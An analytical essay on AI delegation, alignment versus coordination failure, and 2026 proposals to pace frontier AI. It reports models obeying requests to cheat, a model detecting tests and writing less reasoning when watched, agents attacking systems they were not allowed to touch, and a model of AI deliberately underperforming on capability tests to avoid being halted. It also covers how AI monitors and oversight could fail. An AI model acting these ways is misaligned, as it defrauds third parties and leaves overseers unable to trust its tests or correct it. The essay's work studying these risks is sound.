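*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants had no rivals and the machines mostly followed instructions. The researchers showed people in the United States ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60, so cheating gained a participant at most 25 cents.

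In the main experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. They gave the program its instructions in one of three ways:

| How the person reported the rolls | Share who were completely honest |
|---|---|
| Entered each result themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number the die might show | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | about 50% |
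| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated more when their instructions were vaguer. To cheat with rules, they had to write down that a roll of two should be reported as a six, but with a dial they could ask for profit without spelling out any false report. The experiment probably exaggerates the dial's effect, because it counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy as cheating. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. About half delegated whichever kind of instruction was on offer, so the chance to cheat discreetly didn't make delegation more popular.

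The appliance firm's directors told their system only to maximise growth, so if it then cheats its suppliers, they can truthfully say that nobody asked it to.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. But when asked to cheat as much as possible, three of the four AI models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%, while about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. The pattern held in another experiment, in which people reported their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, although the machines cheated less often there.

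These machines were fairly well aligned with the people instructing them, at least on this task, and there was no competitive race. The harm came from the machines' obedience, and it fell on whoever paid the bonuses or on the charity. Human employees who refuse to lie are a check that most organisations never designed, and replacing them with obedient machines removes it. Kulveit and colleagues raised the same worry about automated soldiers who wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd. Aligning machines more closely with the people instructing them could make the problem worse.

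A general reminder about honesty did little to restrain the newer models. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the person's own instructions, worked best. Somebody has to write such a ban for every task, and a person who wants to cheat has no reason to add one. When people could instead choose an agent based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A company that sold honest agents might lose customers to one that didn't, so competition could make this problem worse even though it didn't cause it.

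The stakes were tiny, and the models (GPT‑4, GPT‑4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, so current systems may refuse more or less often. Köbis and colleagues also had people try both delegating and reporting for themselves, then asked which they would choose next time. In both the die-roll and tax experiments, 74% preferred to do the task themselves, including most of those who had cheated. But reporting ten rolls takes a minute and doesn't put anyone at a competitive disadvantage, so the answers show what people prefer when they have little to lose by keeping a decision.

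## What each explanation implies for research and policy

If people are handing power to AI mainly because rivals can't agree to slow down, a new researcher might do best to study how AI-run companies and states could make and keep agreements. If the main problem is that AI systems have the wrong aims, the researcher should study how to make a single system aim for what its principal wants. Critch and Christiano debated this choice in 2021, in the same discussion that covered the production web.

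### Where one more researcher should work

Critch expected companies to pay for alignment anyway, because they want their systems to do as they are told. He accepted that cheaper alignment would make boards less tempted to cut corners. But he thought an extra researcher would do more good by working on how companies and countries that rely on AI could bargain with and govern one another. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

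He didn't want people to leave alignment, and said he would object if anyone tried to make Christiano quit. He was thinking of newcomers, especially those who would otherwise work on making AI more capable. He also had a reason that didn't depend on how many people were already in the field. Rivalry affects what companies and states want from their AI, so a board under pressure may give an obedient system a harmful order.

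Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's story try to align their systems and fail. He thought preserving human values would put a company at very little competitive disadvantage unless alignment turned out to be hard, so working on alignment was the easiest way to reduce that disadvantage. If a badly aligned purchasing system earns the appliance firm £10 million a year and a well-aligned one earns £9 million, research that closes the gap removes every firm's incentive to choose the badly aligned system, without a treaty.

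Shulman's objection was about timing. Once aligned systems are capable enough, they can themselves do the research on cooperation between AI systems. They can't do much about the race to build such systems, because the companies and governments in that race have to reach agreement before anyone has one.

Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement between Critch and Christiano. Suppose disaster requires both serious misalignment and a failure of rivals to agree, and that these are independent, with chances of 40% and 80%. The chance of disaster is then 32%. Cutting the chance of misalignment by one percentage point lowers the chance of disaster by 0.8 points, whereas cutting the chance of coordination failure by one point lowers it by only 0.4. A researcher who works on coordination therefore has to make twice as much progress to do as much good. Critch's claim that coordination research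 is neglected implies that a researcher would make that much more progress there.

Shah guessed that the choice matters less than which topic the researcher finds more interesting. Critch strongly agreed, and complained that whenever he said alignment wasn't the most valuable thing to work on, people took him to mean that nobody should work on it. Another participant replied that Critch had come close to saying that in some of his writing.

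Critch also predicted that people worried about extinction would neglect his topic for at least three to five years. Five years later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately. This supports his prediction of neglect, but the missing tools are for agreements between the people building AI, the kind of coordination Shulman thought urgent.

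### What each view would have researchers do

Critch recommended research on training several AI systems together, on rules for combining many people's preferences, and on fairness and transparency. His hope, as Kosoy summarised it, is that if developers know how to build systems that strike good deals, companies will gain by using them, and regulators will only have to deal with the few that irrationally refuse. The four measures from Sourbut and colleagues are a step towards that, since a developer could use them to test how well its agents cooperate before release. Kulveit and colleagues want research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep human values and influence in a society of people and AI systems. They also suggest AI delegates that would represent individual citizens, and markets in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy.

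If handing power to AI is an alignment failure, the most urgent work now may be on testing. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When told that people were reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Better tests might not have changed that decision, but without them nobody can know how much alignment research has achieved.

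People who think handing power to AI could go well need to know when a system deserves that power. Redwood Research, in its work on deferring to AI, asks for systems that do good work on problems whose answers nobody can check, and that return power when asked. Whether a system meets that standard also matters to people who oppose any handover, because a company could drift into one. In late November 2026, critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand the future to AI. Zvi, in *AI #196*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, thought the company actually had no plan. Amodei replied to the critics at length.

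### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement those employees signed in July, had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the world to have the option to pause, but they didn't ask for a pause.

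The letter's signers said competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that industry leaders increasingly agreed a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. The letter therefore addresses the coordination failure. But the signers wanted to be able to slow down because AI might improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it, which would worry them much less if they expected the AI to be well aligned.

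One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, valued the letter for helping to establish common knowledge. If every appliance board privately wants to keep its monthly review but thinks the others don't, nobody proposes an agreement. A public list of names can easily correct that mistaken belief, though it doesn't stop anyone from breaking an agreement later. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

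### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave a more detailed plan. First, each leading AI company would give independent evaluators employee-level access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

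Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. By the time he proposed one, he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted to remedy the coordination failure so that researchers would have time to repair the alignment failure. A slowdown would be worth much less if companies did no additional safety work.

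The evaluators could help with both failures. They might notice a misaligned system during training, and they would let a company see that its rivals were keeping their word. Amodei called this the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable.

Limits on speed are much harder to verify from outside. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, pointed out that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Amodei had taken the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles as a model. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

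The same piece used a model of a race between a leader and a laggard, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on how far apart the two are, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be and how sure they are that there is anything to win. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. The writer thought Amodei was assuming the last case and trying to prevent it by denying China chips. In the model, though, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, showing Beijing evidence of AI systems going wrong could do more than export controls to prevent a sprint. But the model has only two simplified players, and a real laggard without chips might not be able to make much progress.

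### What has become of the steps

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind welcomed the plan, but governments did not. Alberto reported in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance.

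Both governments nevertheless took small steps within weeks. Reuters reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. A channel like this could give a government the kind of evidence that makes a laggard more cautious in the Leuven model, though it doesn't limit what either country builds.

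On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These mainly guard against misaligned systems and careless managers. The accord does little about competitive pressure because it is voluntary. In the two-company game, a regulator had to impose a fine to stop either company from dropping its checks, and the accord imposes no fines. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

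By the end of November, the first of Amodei's steps, embedded evaluators, had gone furthest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with them, and Zvi's *AI #195* described OpenAI's as "somewhat embedded". *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative, says that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator who earns that much from a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whereas the bank supervisors Amodei gave as a precedent work for the government.

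Amodei now asked for a federal law to limit the speed of AI development, because voluntary promises wouldn't bind everyone. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Regulators could block the training or release of models above certain capability levels if their safeguards weren't good enough. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would also prevent a model from developing its own successor without human involvement.

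The waiting period bears most directly on delegation. If a company takes 100 days to build each model, a 60-day wait extends each generation to 160 days. If AI research systems cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait extends each generation to 70. However good the systems become, the company can't get through more than about six generations a year. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, during which it won't use a new model to research the capabilities of the next one. That much looser limit would allow up to 26 generations a year.

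Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continued, that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Critch was right that companies would pay for alignment. But the transfers came after a summer in which AI agents had attacked systems they weren't supposed to touch. Christiano had warned that companies could try hard at alignment and still fail.

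In November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligent AI could become. That month the company also published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, and proposed using that measure to pace progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

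Such a number would partly answer the objection that nobody can measure the rate of improvement. Embedded evaluators could check it, although satellites could not detect it. But it would miss a good deal of progress, because developers also improve models through later training that doesn't necessarily make them better at predicting text.

### Protecting people's influence

Embedded evaluators and speed limits apply to the companies that build AI, but Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with all of society and recommend four kinds of work.

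"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes four kinds of work. The first is measuring how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking AI's share of national income, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and how many major company decisions they make. The second is limiting AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue they generate. The third is strengthening people's influence with faster democratic procedures and with rules that make AI's work in law or science understandable to humans. The fourth is research on ecosystem alignment.

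Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the limits and taxes are vulnerable to the coordination failure. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt such rules, the strongest economies may be the ones where people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. Giving voters more direct power might not help either, because a distorted culture would then have more influence over the state.

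Davidson objected to the general direction because he thought it would very likely be bad to stop AI from replacing people once there was strong evidence that it was deeply aligned. His objection doesn't apply to the proposals for measurement, since someone who hopes to hand over power safely also needs to know how much people have already handed over. Some of the most concrete figures so far come from Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, and from the study of Claude conversations, which Anthropic employees helped carry out. A government that wanted to regulate delegation would need figures from a source other than Anthropic.

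### Acting while people still have leverage

Mohseni makes six recommendations for the period in which AI still needs people or has something to fear from them.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Track how much AI depends on people, not only how capable it is | People may lose their leverage without noticing |
| Keep the ability to impose costs on AI | Misaligned AI that no longer needs people |
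| Get AI to commit to future terms while people can still halt its development | A failure to reach agreement between people and AI |
| Don't base the decision to halt on capability alone | AI that hides what it can do |
| Penalise misaligned systems enough, and choose monitors from outside the group they watch | Competition that favours misaligned systems |
| Ask who benefits from control of computing | Power concentration |

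The third recommendation addresses a commitment problem. Suppose people now get 10 units under their arrangement with AI, and the AI gets 20. A more capable AI could produce 100 in total, but it would then be strong enough to leave people only 6. If people foresee this, they will halt its development, and both sides will miss out on most of the gains. Both would be better off if the AI could bind itself now to leaving people 15, since it will have less reason to offer that much once it is stronger. But the commitment must still hold if the AI becomes able to outthink whoever enforces it, which may happen one day.

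The fourth recommendation bears on Amodei's proposed law. If regulators stop any system they find to be highly capable, a capable system gains by deliberately doing badly on tests. Suppose the system values continuing at 100 and evaluators catch 30% of these deceptions. Hiding its abilities then benefits the system if the disadvantages of hiding, on the same scale, come to less than 70. In Mohseni's model a well-aligned system hides its abilities too, if it values continuing, so concealment isn't evidence of misalignment. This follows from defining alignment as care for people's wellbeing. A system that was trying to do what its evaluators wanted would presumably show them what it could do.

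Amodei's thresholds depend on safeguards as well as capability. This reduces the problem, but a system that looked weaker than it was would still face looser requirements. Perplexity might be harder to fake because the main stage of training directly lowers it.

Current practice fits the fifth recommendation poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models to watch their own agents, so a training fault in an agent could easily appear in its monitor too. Embedded evaluators come from outside the company, but they can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts themselves. They could bring AI monitors from a different developer, though a company might not want a rival's systems inside its buildings.

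The sixth recommendation raises the question of whom export controls would protect. Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China while continuing to restrict China's access to chips. If that works, the United States and its chip suppliers will keep some leverage over AI, but people in Brazil or Nigeria would be safer only if those who controlled the chips cared what happened to them.

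### What helps on either view

Human checks would survive more easily if keeping them were less of a competitive disadvantage. In the first example of the two appliance firms, a firm that dropped its review took £20 million from its rival, and each board valued the review at £10 million. Suppose better software lets the directors do the review in an afternoon, so that dropping it takes only £8 million from the rival. A board that drops its review while the other keeps its own now ends up with £108 million instead of £110 million. If the other firm drops its review first, the board gets £102 million by keeping its own and £100 million by giving it up. Each board does better by keeping the review whatever the other does, so they don't need to negotiate. The review also gives the directors a chance to notice a disloyal system. But a faster check helps only if it is real, and an officer who approves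 a target in twenty seconds is barely checking it.

Better verification is valuable for similar reasons. A company that can inspect how a system reasons is more likely to find out whether it's loyal, and two companies that can inspect each other's systems can make the conditional commitments Kosoy had in mind. But inspection exposes trade or military secrets, which is partly why Amodei's evaluators work inside each company instead of sending the code to its rivals.

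Reversible delegation helps even if nobody knows which failure is more likely. If the appliance firm can run for a week without its AI system, the directors can take back control when they discover a fault or when their rivals agree to a common rule. Competition could lead firms to stop practising this unless a rule required it of every firm in an industry. Barnett would presumably object to a right to take back power from systems that deserved rights, and Adelstein would want AI to have the final say eventually, but neither objection is strong while AI systems still need testing.

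### Where the advice conflicts

Moderate progress on alignment can encourage people to delegate too much. In the two-company game, improving the systems removed the fear that had kept both companies' checks in place, and left them worse off. This gives alignment researchers a reason to want rules on human checks before companies feel safe enough to drop them, though not a reason to stop their work. Amodei hopes that a leading company can pull others into a "race to the top" by showing that careful practices attract staff and customers. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to set this example, which spurs its rivals to race too. He added that a company could also set an example from second place. Racing to set one is a bad trade if the best practices are still inadequate, as he believes.

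Agreements between companies may also break competition law, as Critch suggested in his story about the boards. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and The New Indian Express describes him as asking for an antitrust exemption. The American Conservative argues that the result would be a cartel, with burdens that only large, established developers could afford. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but doubted that the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

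These critics are right that an agreement could both reduce risk and protect the companies that wrote it. A law avoids part of this problem because it binds every developer without a private deal and could exempt small ones, though large companies could still lobby over where the limits fall. This problem matters more if the danger is a coordination failure, since the remedy then has to restrict competition in some way. If the danger is mainly an alignment failure, governments can do a good deal through testing and research without limiting anyone's output.

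Davidson's advice about timing is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. He suggested leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later, because it would unfold slowly enough for people to study it with help from powerful AI. Takeovers and coups, by contrast, might be too advanced to stop by the time anyone noticed them. For people with limited time, this is a sensible reason to work on sudden dangers first.

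But it assumes that people will notice the gradual danger while they can still act. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to weaken the institutions that would normally correct it. Mohseni's recommendations also lose their force once AI no longer needs people. A government could follow Davidson's advice on taxes and public incomes in any year's budget, as long as it still answers to its voters, but people can demand commitments from AI systems only while they can still halt development.
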